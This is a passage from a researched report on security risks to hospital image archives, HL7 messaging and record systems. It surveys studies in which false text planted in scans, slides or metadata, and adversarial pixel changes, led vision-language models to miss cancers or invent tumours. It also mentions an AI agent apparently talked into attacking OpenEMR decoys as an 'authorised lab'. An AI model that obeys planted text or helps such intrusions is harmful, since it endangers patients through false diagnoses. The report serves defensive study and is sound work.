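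Flaws that expose information can also let an attacker alter it. The Sante archive's web portal sent login details without encryption, and other faults could have let an attacker steal the cookie that keeps a user logged in. An attacker with a radiographer's login can do whatever the radiographer can, and CISA rates the unencrypted logins as a high risk to the integrity of data as well as its confidentiality. Another fault let remote attackers with at least a basic account create files on the server. Santesoft has released an update, and CISA knew of no attacks using any of these flaws when it published its notice.

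The most serious flaws are those that let an attacker run code on an archive server, because that code can often read, change or delete whatever the archive's own software can. One such flaw, which became public in spring 2026, affects DCMTK, an open-source toolkit that many imaging products contain. Yaben and colleagues had found DCMTK on 1,477 of the exposed machines, more than any other software. Even the newest version available in January, which 420 of those machines were running, had the flaw.

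Some operators responded once a fix was available. Yaben and colleagues saw signs of software updates on 87 services between their scans, most often to the corrected version of DCMTK. They saw no similar activity among another 700 installations, which were so old that they still had a comparable flaw from 2022. This suggests that publicity mainly prompts operators who are already paying attention.

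Archives from the company INFINITT have had related problems. In 2025 a researcher at the Shadowserver Foundation, a security non-profit, reported flaws that let an attacker upload arbitrary files. One could lead to a takeover of the system, according to The HIPAA Journal, and INFINITT fixed them in a new version. In November 2026 JVN, a Japanese government-backed service, published *INFINITT Healthcare製INFINITT PACS System Managerにおける複数の任意コード実行の脆弱性*, a notice of several flaws that let an attacker run code in INFINITT's archive management software.

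Two recalls in 2026 explicitly involve changes to data. In *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk*, Yesil (2026) reported in November that a flaw in Intelerad's IntelePACS allows attackers to take over an administrator's session, after which they could modify or delete study data and lock out legitimate users. The FDA put the recall in Class 2, the middle of its three levels. Hospitals can keep using the software, but Intelerad has told them to restrict access while it develops patches.

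The earlier recall concerns GE HealthCare's Centricity Universal Viewer, which displays mammograms and other images. The HIPAA Journal's *FDA Issues Recall Notice for GE HealthCare Centricity Universal Viewer* describes a flaw that an unauthorised person could exploit to manipulate data or make the system unavailable. The company began the recall on January 30, 2026, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Centricity Universal Viewer 6.0* (2026).

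The equipment that produces a medical image may be no more trustworthy than the archive that stores it. *GE HealthCare recalls 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability* (Iversen, 2026) describes a fault in how an image server supplied with some CT machines authenticates users. The recall covers only 24 systems in the United States.

All of these notices describe what an attacker could do, but they don't show that anyone has done it. "Manipulate data" can mean anything from deleting a study to rewriting one convincingly. The IntelePACS recall is probably the most relevant to a hospital worried about false content, because it lists modified studies as a consequence and affects the system that would pass them on to other software.

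### Whether anyone has tampered with a scan

The internet surveys and security notices describe no real case in which an outsider changed a patient's images. Po-Hao Chen likewise remarks that there are no published data on successful attacks against radiology departments. The closest case involves a related kind of software. Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) reports that attackers have exploited a flaw that let them write files to servers running MONAI Label, an AI tool for marking up scans.

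Decoy servers offer some evidence of what strangers try to do. Brüggemann and colleagues ran one in Germany from November 2024 to August 2025 that imitated DICOM, FHIR and HL7 services. It logged 3,425 DICOM requests from 1,283 addresses. About 87% were simple checks that the server responded, and 12% were searches for data. Some of the traffic came from companies that routinely map the internet, and some came from visitors who could not be identified. Nobody contacted the decoy's 14 FHIR services or its three HL7 services.

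That silence probably means that nobody was scanning the whole internet for HL7 or FHIR at the time. As the researchers point out, it doesn't mean that attackers ignore those protocols. Their decoy gave fixed replies and wasn't made to look like part of a hospital, so someone targeting a particular hospital would have had no reason to visit it.

Elzer and colleagues built a more convincing decoy, DICOMHawk, and ran it for 424 days from June 2025, first in two locations and later in three. They filled it with real, anonymised scans under invented names, and it could accept uploads. In 9,889 DICOM sessions, visitors searched 26 times, asked to retrieve a study once, and never tried to store an image. Most of the searches came from one address at an academic institution, which the team thinks was running a long-term research survey.

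This is the most relevant evidence on write access because attackers could have planted something on the decoy and none did. An older decoy called Dicompot, which Yaben and colleagues ran for 324 days, provides no evidence on this because it doesn't support uploads. It logged 15 searches from three sources, with 12 coming from one academic institution.

Yaben and colleagues suspect that skilled attackers recognised Dicompot as a fake and left. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, had labelled it a honeypot. This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete, because Shodan classified DICOMHawk as a genuine medical device and its visitors did little more than Dicompot's. Perhaps few people are interested in unknown image archives, or those who are want to steal data and see nothing to gain from adding any.

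DICOMHawk also had a web login page, which received 76,614 failed login attempts, nearly all from automated attacks on unrelated software. Only 40 used medically themed credentials, such as the names of hospital departments, and no one got in. Elzer and colleagues note that the weak passwords in these attempts may reflect what healthcare staff use.

The decoys are good evidence that indiscriminate tampering with exposed archives is rare. They provide much less evidence about targeted tampering, because someone who wants to change one patient's diagnosis needs access to the archive that holds that patient's scans, and none of the decoys was in a hospital's network. Successful tampering is also much less conspicuous than ransomware and might go unreported, so the absence of known cases is only weakly reassuring.

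### Scans that other providers send

Hospitals also accept scans from outside, so an outsider's data can reach an archive without a break-in. A patient may bring a disc from another hospital, or a clinic may send its images ahead of an appointment. Yaben and colleagues describe DICOM as the main protocol for exchanging images within and between institutions, increasingly over the internet.

An attacker using this route would just need a chance to alter the scan before it was sent, not a flaw in the receiving hospital's software. A digital signature would help only if the original scanner or hospital had applied it before the tampering. If a clinic signed the file afterwards, the signature would show only that the altered scan had not changed since it was signed.

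This route is also more limited than a break-in. A sender can usually supply only new files, often for a single patient, and cannot reach the scans already in the archive. The hospital knows which provider sent the files, which makes an investigation easier and may deter a culprit. An intruder using an administrator's session in an archive could act under someone else's name and change many patients' studies.

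A hospital's risk from incoming scans depends partly on the security of the partners that send them. Some of the exposed systems that Yaben and colleagues traced to clinics ran archive software without the certification that medical products normally need. Even a large hospital with a security team and a well-protected archive receives images from places that have neither.

None of the surveys measured how often scans from other providers contain false or hostile content, and internet scanning could not reveal it. Yaben and colleagues' first recommendation is to take all DICOM services off the public internet, since they found none that needed to be there. That would keep out strangers who connect over the internet, but not a tampered scan that a patient brings in on a disc.

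## Whether outsiders can alter HL7 messages and patient records

Mirsky's team needed deep learning to put a convincing tumour into a CT scan. Falsifying a blood test only requires changing a number, and inventing a history of melanoma requires one sentence. Getting false information into a patient's record is harder. An outsider could break into the systems that carry and store records, but hospitals also accept text every day from referring doctors, other hospitals and patients, none of whom need to break in to send it.

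### Why a receiver believes an HL7 v2 message

The designers of HL7 v2 assumed a closed network with reliable equipment and no malicious devices, according to HITB's *Is There a Doctor in The House?*, the abstract of a security conference talk. The sender's name in a message is ordinary text, and the standard provides no signature for the receiver to check it against, so a message from an intruder's computer can look the same as one from the laboratory.

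WithSecure's *HL7Magic* explains that a message without its required entries will not parse, but this check doesn't detect false values. If someone changes a sodium level from 142 to 122, the message is still well formed, and software that compares the result with the normal range will flag low sodium, not tampering. The receiver's acknowledgement confirms that the message arrived but doesn't normally repeat the result, so the laboratory can't tell from it whether anyone changed the number on the way.

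Haselhorst (2017), who studied how to attack and defend HL7, called it "unencrypted and unverified". That is a fair description of the standard on its own, but a hospital can send HL7 v2 messages through an encrypted connection in which each machine proves its identity with a certificate. This would stop most tampering in transit. However, someone has to install and renew the certificates on every device, including old laboratory machines that may not support them.

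### The 2018 demonstration

In August 2018 Christian Dameff, an emergency physician, Jeffrey Tully, an anaesthesiology resident, and Maxwell Bland, a computer science student, demonstrated the problem at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. According to UC San Diego's *How unsecured, obsolete medical record systems and medical devices put patient lives* (2018), they built a test network of laboratory devices, computers and servers instead of using a working hospital's. They put their own computer between the devices and the record system, where it intercepted blood and urine results, changed them and sent them on.

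The team made one set of normal blood results look like diabetic ketoacidosis, a severe complication of diabetes. Doctors treat this with an insulin drip, which could put a healthy person in a coma or kill them. In another set, the team made the patient's potassium look extremely low. Treating this with a potassium drip would cause a heart attack in a healthy person, probably a fatal one.

Other researchers had already published the weaknesses in HL7. Dameff and colleagues added medical knowledge about which changes would lead a doctor to give a harmful treatment.

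The demonstration used real laboratory devices, so it is good evidence that someone in that position can falsify results. It is weaker evidence of what would happen to a patient. A doctor might notice that a patient with critical blood results looks well and order the test again. A model drafting a report can't make that check because it doesn't see the patient, although few radiology reports depend on a single potassium level.

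An attacker would also need access to the hospital's network. The team changed test results rather than written reports. HL7 v2 gives written reports no extra protection, so a changed sentence in one would presumably have got through too.

### What has changed since 2018

Dameff and colleagues hoped that FHIR, which supports encrypted communication, could replace the older HL7 v2 standard, but nearly all US healthcare organisations were still using it in 2024. Almost none of the HL7 services that Brüggemann and colleagues found online supported encryption. Services that strangers can reach are probably worse run than most, so support for encryption may be more common inside hospital networks.

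Bland considered network segmentation, which limits each device to communicating with one server, the best protection because an intruder on one machine cannot easily reach the others. It requires no new standard. Many hospitals may have adopted it since, but internet surveys can't measure how many have.

The team also wanted the FDA to consider cybersecurity when it approves medical devices. A US law passed in December 2022 now requires manufacturers to submit security plans for new devices that can connect to the internet. The law does little for equipment hospitals already own. In 2018 many medical devices still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting, and hospitals could not easily take them offline for upgrades.

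A more recent demonstration suggests that the weakness remains. According to *HL7Magic*, Conference Intel's review of a talk at the 44CON security conference in 2024, Katie Inns connected herself to a patient monitor and manipulated its data live.

### The software that routes messages

Connecting every hospital system directly to every other quickly becomes unmanageable, since 20 systems would need up to 190 links. Many hospitals instead use an integration engine, a program that receives each message, translates it into the form the next system expects and forwards it. With an engine, 20 systems need only 20 links, one from each system to the engine.

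This gives an intruder who controls the engine unusual power. The engine has to open and rewrite messages, so encrypting the connections does not hide their contents from the intruder. The receiving systems are set up to accept messages from the engine and would be unlikely to reject an altered one.

Mirth Connect, from NextGen Healthcare, is a widely known engine. MITRE's *CVE-2023-43208*, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes a flaw in it with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. An attacker can exploit it without a login, and the entry rates the possible damage to data integrity as high. The official entry contradicts TechRadar's *CISA issues warning for new actively exploited NextGen Healthcare Mirth Connect vulnerability*, which says the flaw requires authentication. The flaw affects versions before 4.4.1. It resulted from an incomplete fix for an earlier flaw, according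 to INCIBE's *CVE-2023-43208*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue on May 20, 2024, and set a June 10 deadline to apply the vendor's remedies or, if there were none, stop using the product. The listing, which GCVE's *CVE-2023-43208* reproduces, also records that ransomware campaigns have used the flaw.

Criminals have therefore exploited software that carries clinical messages, which is stronger evidence than a laboratory test. But the listing contains no mention of altered messages, and ransomware groups have little need to alter any because they make money by locking systems or threatening to publish stolen data.

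### The attacks on OpenEMR

Record systems are another target. OpenEMR is a free, open-source program that medical practices use for patient records, appointments, prescriptions and billing. An estimated 100,000 providers use it, serving more than 200 million patients.

Public catalogues listed more than 100 new OpenEMR flaws in November 2026. The security company VulnCheck published many of them in batches on November 8 and 13. It also put real but vulnerable copies of the software online as decoys in seven countries. The first attacks came on November 9. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026), by VulnCheck's chief technology officer, reports that the decoys had recorded 1,053 attacks through eight flaws by November 27. OpenEMR had released a fixed version on October 26, according to ThreatRoundup's *OpenEMR Attacked a Day After Disclosure* (2026), so users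 had nearly two weeks to update before the first batch.

All the attacks came from 12 internet addresses, and 637 of the attacks occurred in a spike on November 17. Baines attributes the attacks to a small number of actors using purpose-built tools, perhaps made by AI. One actor claimed to be an "authorised lab" while attacking decoys in five countries. According to ThreatRoundup, VulnCheck suspects that this actor was an AI agent whose operator had persuaded it that the test was authorised.

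Just over half of the attacks used SQL injection. Another 360 used three flaws that let an attacker read and write files on the server. Starks (2026), in *Attackers move swiftly to exploit flaws in OpenEMR*, quotes Baines as saying the attackers aimed to "steal database credentials, plant webshells, and establish persistent access". A web shell is a small program that lets an intruder run commands on a server later. In under four minutes, one attacker stole the database password, wrote a test file to several places on the server and checked that each copy was there.

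Baines describes no altered patient records. The intruders probably had much of the access they would need to alter records, because OpenEMR uses the same database password to save a patient's details. They used that access to steal credentials and secure a way back in.

Attackers were writing files to the OpenEMR decoys by the second day, whereas nobody stored a scan in the decoy image archive that Elzer and colleagues ran in 424 days. Record systems attract capable intruders, but decoys are again weak evidence about targeted tampering.

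VulnCheck sells information about attacks and had published many of the flaws itself, so it has some interest in making the threat look urgent. But its decoys were working copies of the software, which makes its evidence more direct than a scan of version numbers. On November 30, CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws contained none of the more than 200 OpenEMR flaws recorded over the past decade, so a practice that relied on it would have learned about Mirth Connect but not about these attacks.

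HC3's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in OpenEMR Electronic Health Records System* (2023), an alert for the US health sector, covered three flaws in an older version of OpenEMR that could expose sensitive information or let an attacker compromise the whole system. More recently, the security company Aisle found 39 problems in OpenEMR, most of them missing or faulty checks on what a user may do. Attackers could use some of these to alter patient information, according to OffSeq's *38 Vulnerabilities Found in OpenEMR Medical Software*. Such a flaw might let someone with a limited login change records they should only be able to view, or should not see at all.

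OpenEMR matters even to hospitals that have never used it, because their patients' earlier records may come from one of the many small clinics, therapists and community health centres that use it.

### The hospital flaw that Gemini found

In autumn 2026, Google disclosed that its Gemini 4 Argon model had found a critical flaw that earlier frontier models had missed in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). The security company Wiz has been using the model, which Google announced on September 30 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*), in a free programme that scans critical public infrastructure for weaknesses.

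The flaw gave read access to sensitive personal information, and Google did not mention any ability to change records. Google also didn't name the software or say whether a fix existed. Withholding the name makes sense if hospitals are still vulnerable, but without it outsiders can't judge how many patients the flaw affects or what else an attacker could do with it.

The finding is more useful as evidence of how quickly AI can find weaknesses that people and older models missed. This speed helps defenders only if hospitals install the fixes before attackers develop their own tools, which took attackers one day after the OpenEMR flaws became public.

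### Text that enters without a break-in

Much of the text in a record legitimately comes from people outside the hospital. A family doctor writes a referral letter, another hospital sends a discharge summary, and a patient fills in a questionnaire or sends a message through an online portal. Staff can check that a letter belongs to the right patient, but they usually can't verify its account of an illness ten years ago because the hospital has no record of its own to compare it with.

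Clinicians then reuse much of what they find in the record. *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (Wang, Khanna and Najafi, 2017) traced the source of text in 23,630 hospital progress notes by 460 clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco. In a typical note, clinicians had typed 18% of the text by hand, copied 46% and imported 36%, for instance by having the software insert a medication list or test results.

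Those notes came from general medicine wards at one medical centre. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) covered the whole University of Pennsylvania health system, with more than 104 million notes written between 2015 and 2020 about nearly two million patients. In those notes, 50.1% of the text duplicated earlier text about the same patient. The share rose from 33% in 2015 to 54% in 2020, though some of that rise may be because later notes had more earlier ones to match.

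The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable because Wang and colleagues recorded how the text entered each note, while Steinkamp and colleagues compared the notes' wording. Steinkamp and colleagues also found that about 46% of the duplicated text originally came from a different author, so roughly 23% of all the text in the notes repeated somebody else's earlier words.

Neither study looked for deliberate falsehoods, and most copied text is probably harmless. A patient's surgical history doesn't change from day to day, and retyping it would introduce mistakes. But copying can also preserve a false statement and hide its source. A claim in a referral letter might reappear in an admission note and then in a week of progress notes, each signed by a hospital doctor who had never contacted the letter's author. Correcting the admission note would leave the later copies unchanged.

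Better provenance records would solve only part of this problem. FHIR can record who created a note and when, but that information may not identify the source of all the text the author pasted in.

### Stealing a record and falsifying one

The known attacks on messaging and record software show that intruders can get in and sometimes write to the server. None of the accounts describes an outsider changing a patient's diagnosis or planting text for a model to read. Theft and ransom are enough to explain what the intruders did. A stolen record is not by itself evidence of tampering, even when the same access would have allowed both.

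Outsiders routinely write text that ends up in patient records, and they don't need a software flaw to do it. But there is no evidence showing whether anyone has used this route to deceive a model, or how often.

An intruder who controls an integration engine could change messages about thousands of patients, while a person who sends a false letter can usually affect only one, and the letter has a name on it. A break-in is therefore the greater danger to a hospital as a whole, even if a false letter is far easier to produce.

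Large-scale tampering may be easier to uncover afterwards than a letter that was false from the start, because investigators may be able to compare the altered data with the original. The laboratory may still hold the correct value of a blood result that someone changed on its way to the record, and an old backup may contain the original version of an altered note. A false letter has no correct version, so exposing it takes a call to the supposed author, a question to the patient or a new test.

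The case for putting ordinary hazards first is therefore stronger for break-ins than for false letters. Better network security would do almost nothing to stop a false letter from a real clinic, and hospitals can't refuse outside letters because doctors need them to treat patients safely.

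## How models respond to misleading content inside medical images

An attacker can try to mislead a model through a scan by adding text for the model to read or by changing the pixels so that it misjudges the anatomy. Most published experiments use text. Researchers add false text to images with known diagnoses and count how many of the model's answers change.

### Missed cancers and invented tumours

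Clusmann and colleagues ran the founding experiment on four models from 2024. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed, easily visible cancers, with three patients for each type of image: liver CT, liver MRI, liver ultrasound, melanoma photographs, endoscopy and microscope slides. Each model had to describe the image in a set format. In 594 attacks, they added a misleading instruction to the typed request, to the image itself, or to another image shown just before it.

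GPT-4o missed 22% of the lesions in unaltered images and 89% under attack. The miss rate rose from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus, and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core. The study defines attack success rate as the increase in this rate, which was 67 percentage points for GPT-4o and 40 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The attacks worked on every type of image. Average success ranged from 32% for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61% for microscope slides, although three patients per type is too few to rank the image types. GPT-4o and Reka Core followed hard-to-see text about as often as obvious text, while both Claude models followed hard-to-see text less often. Text in the preceding image had a weaker effect overall, but it still matters for chat panels like the London plug-in, which resends the earlier conversation with every question.

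The study is good evidence that the weakness exists across very different kinds of image. It gives little indication of how often an attack would succeed in a hospital today, because all four models have since been replaced and the 594 attacks were repeated variations on the same 18 pictures. Every picture contained a cancer, so the experiment could only show models missing disease.

Akbasli and colleagues tested the opposite error on a much larger scale. They asked ten models whether 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumour, and analysed 27,000 answers. Without an attack, the median accuracy was 69%. When they put a visible false radiology report into the images, all ten models reported a tumour in every healthy brain, and the median attack success rate was 0.97.

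Text that human reviewers could not see had a median success rate of 0.57 and lowered the models' median accuracy to 43%, which is worse than chance. The models reported tumours in a median of 84% of healthy brains, up from about 41% before the images were altered. Even the original rate would have been too high for any radiology department to accept.

A defensive prompt lowered the success rate of the hidden text from 57% to 44% and raised accuracy to 56%. Even with this prompt, three of the ten models reported a tumour in every healthy brain. Clusmann and colleagues had tried an ethical instruction, which significantly helped only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cutting successful attacks on that model from 64.8% to 27.8%.

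A missed cancer is probably more dangerous than a false report of one. A radiologist will look for a reported tumour before acting on it, but nobody has a reason to look again if the draft describes the scan as normal.

### What the model still sees

These results do not show whether the text overrides a model's final answer or changes what the model reports seeing. Zhang and colleagues investigated this with their 100 surgical clips, which covered eight tasks, including spotting a polyp, noticing bleeding, rating a surgeon's skill, and finding a sponge or needle still inside the patient. The table gives each model's overall accuracy.

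| Model | No attack | False text shown briefly | False text throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 71% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 39% | 16% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 44% | 24% |

When the text stayed on screen, Qwen's performance fell further and ended lower than that of GPT-o4-mini-high, which Zhang and colleagues call the most vulnerable model. Qwen's figures exclude the 7% of requests it refused to answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant and occasionally flagged that the on-screen text did not match the video.

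In the ten-clip bleeding test, Gemini 2.5 Pro always judged the blood's colour, flow, source and amount correctly when there was no attack. With false text on screen, its accuracy on these four features ranged from 73% to 90%, and 77% of its verdicts were correct. Across the models, the false text reduced accuracy most for flow and amount and affected colour relatively little.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the text corrupts the model's perception early, rather than merely overriding its verdict at the end. Their results are also consistent with the model adopting the text's verdict and then writing observations to match, since its written reasoning is not a direct record of how it reached an answer. Researchers would have to examine the model's internal workings to distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a surgeon who checked the reasoning could find false observations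 that support a false verdict.

The attack also worked on clips without bleeding, where text claiming that there was bleeding reduced Qwen's accuracy from 70% to 3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 90% to 67%.

Misleading text appears to sway models' answers more than other misleading material does. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) introduced a set of 240 chest X-ray cases to measure how often a model gives up a correct answer when something else contradicts the image. Misleading text changed an average of 46% to 78% of correct answers to wrong ones, depending on where the text supposedly came from. Misleading visual material, such as an earlier X-ray, did so for 36% to 62%.

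The larger difference was in which wrong answer the models chose. Of the answers that changed, 75% matched the false diagnosis when the misleading content was text, compared with only 18% when it was visual. Lee and colleagues had the models answer directly, so the gap might be smaller for a model that reasons first.

### Labels that nobody meant as an attack

Pathologists often write on glass slides. They circle suspicious tissue, note how many lymph nodes contain cancer, or mark an area for genetic testing. Once a scanner digitises the slide, this writing becomes part of the image.

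In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues first measured how common such marks are. Across 3,795 slides in a large public research archive, an average of 11.6% had pen marks, ranging from 0.9% in an ovarian cancer collection to 32.8% in a prostate cancer one. Five German pathology institutes then each checked at least 100 random cases from the previous five years. On average, 18.1% of their slides had marks, and two thirds of the marked slides contained readable text. The paper's discussion gives a figure of around 25%, higher than either average, but even the lower figures mean a model reading routine slides would regularly encounter handwriting.

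The researchers then tested Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on slides with no label, a true label or a false one. The models had to judge a bowel tumour's stage, count the lymph nodes containing breast cancer, or identify a thyroid tumour's mutation. Without labels, average accuracy was 52%, 31% and 64% on the three tasks. With false labels, no model got any answers right. With true labels, both Claude models scored 100% and GPT-4o scored 84%.

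Even a logo could mislead the models. Researchers invented two cancer centres, each specialising in one organ, and put their watermarks on slides of prostate and ovarian cancer. The models identified the cancer correctly in 90% to 100% of cases when the centre's specialism matched the slide, but in only 0% to 9% when it didn't.

The researchers asked the models to flag anything suspicious, but false labels significantly increased the number of flags in only one of the three tasks. Telling the models to look only at the tissue and ignore labels did not significantly change their accuracy.

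These striking results don't mean that pen marks would often cause wrong diagnoses. The researchers wrote the false labels themselves, and although they counted how many real slides have marks, they didn't measure how many of those marks are wrong. Many marks give only a case number or an institution's name. A pathologist's note about a tumour is also usually correct, as Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that follows it will usually be right.

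The more common problem may be that the model only rewords the note a pathologist has already written on the slide. A hospital using the model as a second reader might mistake this for an independent opinion, and if the note were wrong, the model would appear to confirm it. Marked slides can also make a model look much better in testing than it is, since correct labels raised these models' performance from mediocre to nearly perfect.

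Radiology images can also contain markings comparable to pen marks. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, mention screenshots of teaching files that still show the diagnosis, and labels that software adds when it exports a picture from an archive. Nobody has counted these as Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues counted pen marks, so it is hard to say how often a radiology model would receive images containing text that states a diagnosis.

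### Newer, specialised and tool-using models

The surgical study contains some evidence that better models might solve the problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 50% accuracy under sustained attack, compared with 22% for its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, on the same clips.

Güler and colleagues found no such progress in even newer models. In April 2026 they showed 52 close-up skin images, half harmless moles and half invasive melanomas, to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models were right 58% to 62% of the time. When the researchers added one small word giving the opposite diagnosis, accuracy fell to 1.9% or less for every model. The same word in the file's metadata had almost the same effect.

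The result is so close to zero partly because of the test's design. The models chose between two answers, and the added word was always the wrong one, so any model that simply repeated it would score zero. Güler and colleagues call this a worst case because their hypothetical attacker already knows the correct diagnosis. The models almost always repeated the word, but this result does not show how often a less informed attacker would cause harm.

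The rest of each answer gave little reason to suspect the diagnosis. The models' accuracy on other details they had to estimate, such as the patient's age and the lesion's size and location, fell by only 1.6 percentage points on average. Their stated confidence stayed about the same or rose. A doctor who repeated the question as a check would become more convinced of the error. When the researchers asked three times with the false word in place, the models gave the same wrong answer every time in at least 98% of cases. Without an attack, the models changed their diagnosis across the three attempts in 15% to 25% of cases.

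Weak skill at reading the images may explain part of this. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22 of the 26 melanomas in untouched images, and a model that can barely tell a melanoma from a mole has little basis for rejecting a false label. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised bleeding in every untouched surgical clip and still did so 77% of the time under attack. But accuracy on untouched images does not reliably protect a model. In the pen-mark study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 93% of the thyroid mutations on unlabelled slides and none of them on falsely labelled ones.

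Training on medical images is another possible remedy. *Potential weakness of popular AI models*, an announcement from EKFZ for Digital Health, the Dresden research centre behind the pen-mark study, says that models trained specifically for pathology are "presumably less prone to errors" of this kind. The study tested only general commercial models, so it does not show whether this is true.

The little evidence available suggests that medical models are more easily misled by false text than general ones. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, compared three image-search models on skin photographs. False text in the picture influenced the two models with biomedical training more than the general one. Of the two small language models they tested, the medical one gave stable wrong answers in 48% of attacked cases, compared with 40% for the general one. Tests of five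 small models can't settle the matter, but a hospital should not assume that a product labelled medical will resist false text.

They mainly studied an agent that combines several tools. One tool outlines the skin lesion and another searches a reference collection for similar cases. A language model then uses the search results and the photograph to decide whether the lesion is cancer. The tools and the language model are useful checks on each other only if they fail independently, and here both depend on the same photograph.

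Under attack, the agent's tools made it less accurate than a language model working alone. Paul and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of cancers and non-cancers that a system identifies correctly. False text cut it from 74% to 38% for the language model alone, and from about 77% to between 25% and 27% for the agent, depending on the order in which the tools ran. The text skewed the agent's search towards cases with the false diagnosis, and the agent's language model then treated those cases as further evidence.

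The team also calculated how many failures a simple comparison of the two opinions could reveal. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong opinions are always the same wrong opinion, so disagreement appears only when exactly one of them is wrong:

share of failures revealed = cases in which exactly one is wrong ÷ cases in which at least one is wrong

The comparison could reveal 57% of failures when the tool searched with the whole photograph, but only 29% when the software first cropped the photograph to the lesion, because cropping kept the writing legible to the search tool. The two versions were almost equally accurate on untouched images, so ordinary testing would not have shown which was safer. Photographs from a second hospital, in Argentina, produced the same pattern.

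### Altered images without words

An adversarial image needs no text, only calculated pixel changes that people are unlikely to notice. By contrast, radiologists could see the false tumours that Mirsky's team put into CT scans too.

Readable text and adversarial changes need different defences. Software can find and cover text, but a text detector can't find adversarial changes. These changes are harder to make, because calculating them takes expertise and computing power, whereas anyone can write a false sentence. They may also fail on models they were not designed for.

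Random flaws do much less damage, so poor image quality alone does not explain the effect. Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, added mild faults such as noise, motion and rotation to medical images. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% on brain MRI scans, 9% on retinal scans and 10% on chest X-rays. There were exceptions, including one medical model whose accuracy on X-rays fell by 38.5% after noise was added. When the faults were severe enough to make an image unreadable, the models reported a problem less than a fifth of the time.

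Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, deliberately altered images from a set of 1,000, including X-rays, CT and MRI, and tested them on six models, two of them specialised for medicine. An AI judge scored how far the attack moved each answer towards a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The attack scored 0.79 and 0.75 on the two small general models and just under 0.5 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the medical models, it scored 0.68 for BioMedLlama-Vision and about 0.39 for MedVLM-R1.

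These scores reflect the content of an answer rather than the number of wrong answers, so they are not attack success rates. A separate test on 100 chest X-rays did count wrong answers, and in it the attack succeeded against BioMedLlama-Vision more than 90% of the time.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that models built for reasoning resist such attacks better. That may be true, but the two models they single out, MedVLM-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, differ from the others in more than their reasoning. The paper's comparison with older attacks also needs caution, because the text gives the best earlier result against GPT-5 as 0.225, while the results table includes one of 0.33.

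The paper describes the altered images as stealthy enough to deceive human experts. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior doctor, rated the images and preferred their quality to that of images made with two earlier methods. This shows that the changes are less conspicuous than those made by the earlier methods, but not that a radiologist at a diagnostic screen would miss them.

An attacker would not normally know what question a doctor was going to ask. In *SPARTA*, Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for changes that would work across many questions. They reported an average success rate of 67% on three medical models, compared with 62% for an earlier method. Both methods succeeded more than half the time, which matters more than the small improvement.

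However, adversarial changes are fragile. When Ghosh and colleagues passed their images through common protective filters, the score for one of the general models fell from 0.75 to about 0.5, and BioMedLlama-Vision's fell from 0.68 to about 0.3. Hospital software often compresses or resizes a picture before a model receives it, which might weaken an attack similarly. Nobody in these studies tested this on a working hospital system.

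### From edited files to a hospital's archive

The experiments with readable text also did not test the attacks in a working hospital system. The researchers edited images and gave them directly to the models. Clusmann and colleagues took their CT and MRI images from hospital servers, but carried out the attacks in a simulation. Zhang and colleagues sent public surgical videos to the models through the developers' programming interfaces, and Güler and colleagues uploaded public images through consumer websites. No team stored an altered scan in an image archive, opened it in a viewer and let the hospital's own software pass it to a model.

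That route could make a large difference. The London plug-in's gatekeeper might cover planted text, but the Novara viewer has no automatic check and would probably pass it on. Even the order of two processing steps changed the outcome for the agent that Paul and colleagues built.

Most of these experiments also showed the model a single image, while a system drafting a report on a CT examination might receive hundreds of slices, with false text on only some of them. The nearest equivalent is the surgical videos, where brief text did less damage than text that stayed on screen. False text would probably have a somewhat weaker effect in a large scan too, but no one has measured it.

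None of the models were approved for clinical use in the tasks they performed. Zhang and colleagues describe theirs as research tools, and Güler and colleagues say that the consumer systems they tested are not certified for clinical decisions. A finished product might use a differently trained model or refuse to answer when text and image conflict. A hospital cannot use these studies, or the vendor's accuracy figures for untouched images, to determine whether the product does either.

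The newest models tested with planted text are the three from April 2026, and later ones have already replaced them. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026), a study from November, tested a related weakness by removing lesions from images instead of adding false text. It found that models could still give the same answers, which suggests that at least some of those answers did not depend on the visible evidence. A model that uses the image so little would have little basis for rejecting a false label, but this is an inference that has not yet been tested.

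## How models respond to false headers and false notes

Güler and colleagues found that one false word in a photograph's metadata misled models almost as often as the same word in the picture. Metadata, referral letters and old reports enter a model as ordinary text, so a filter for writing in the pixels does not protect against false text in them.

### A false header for an incomplete scan

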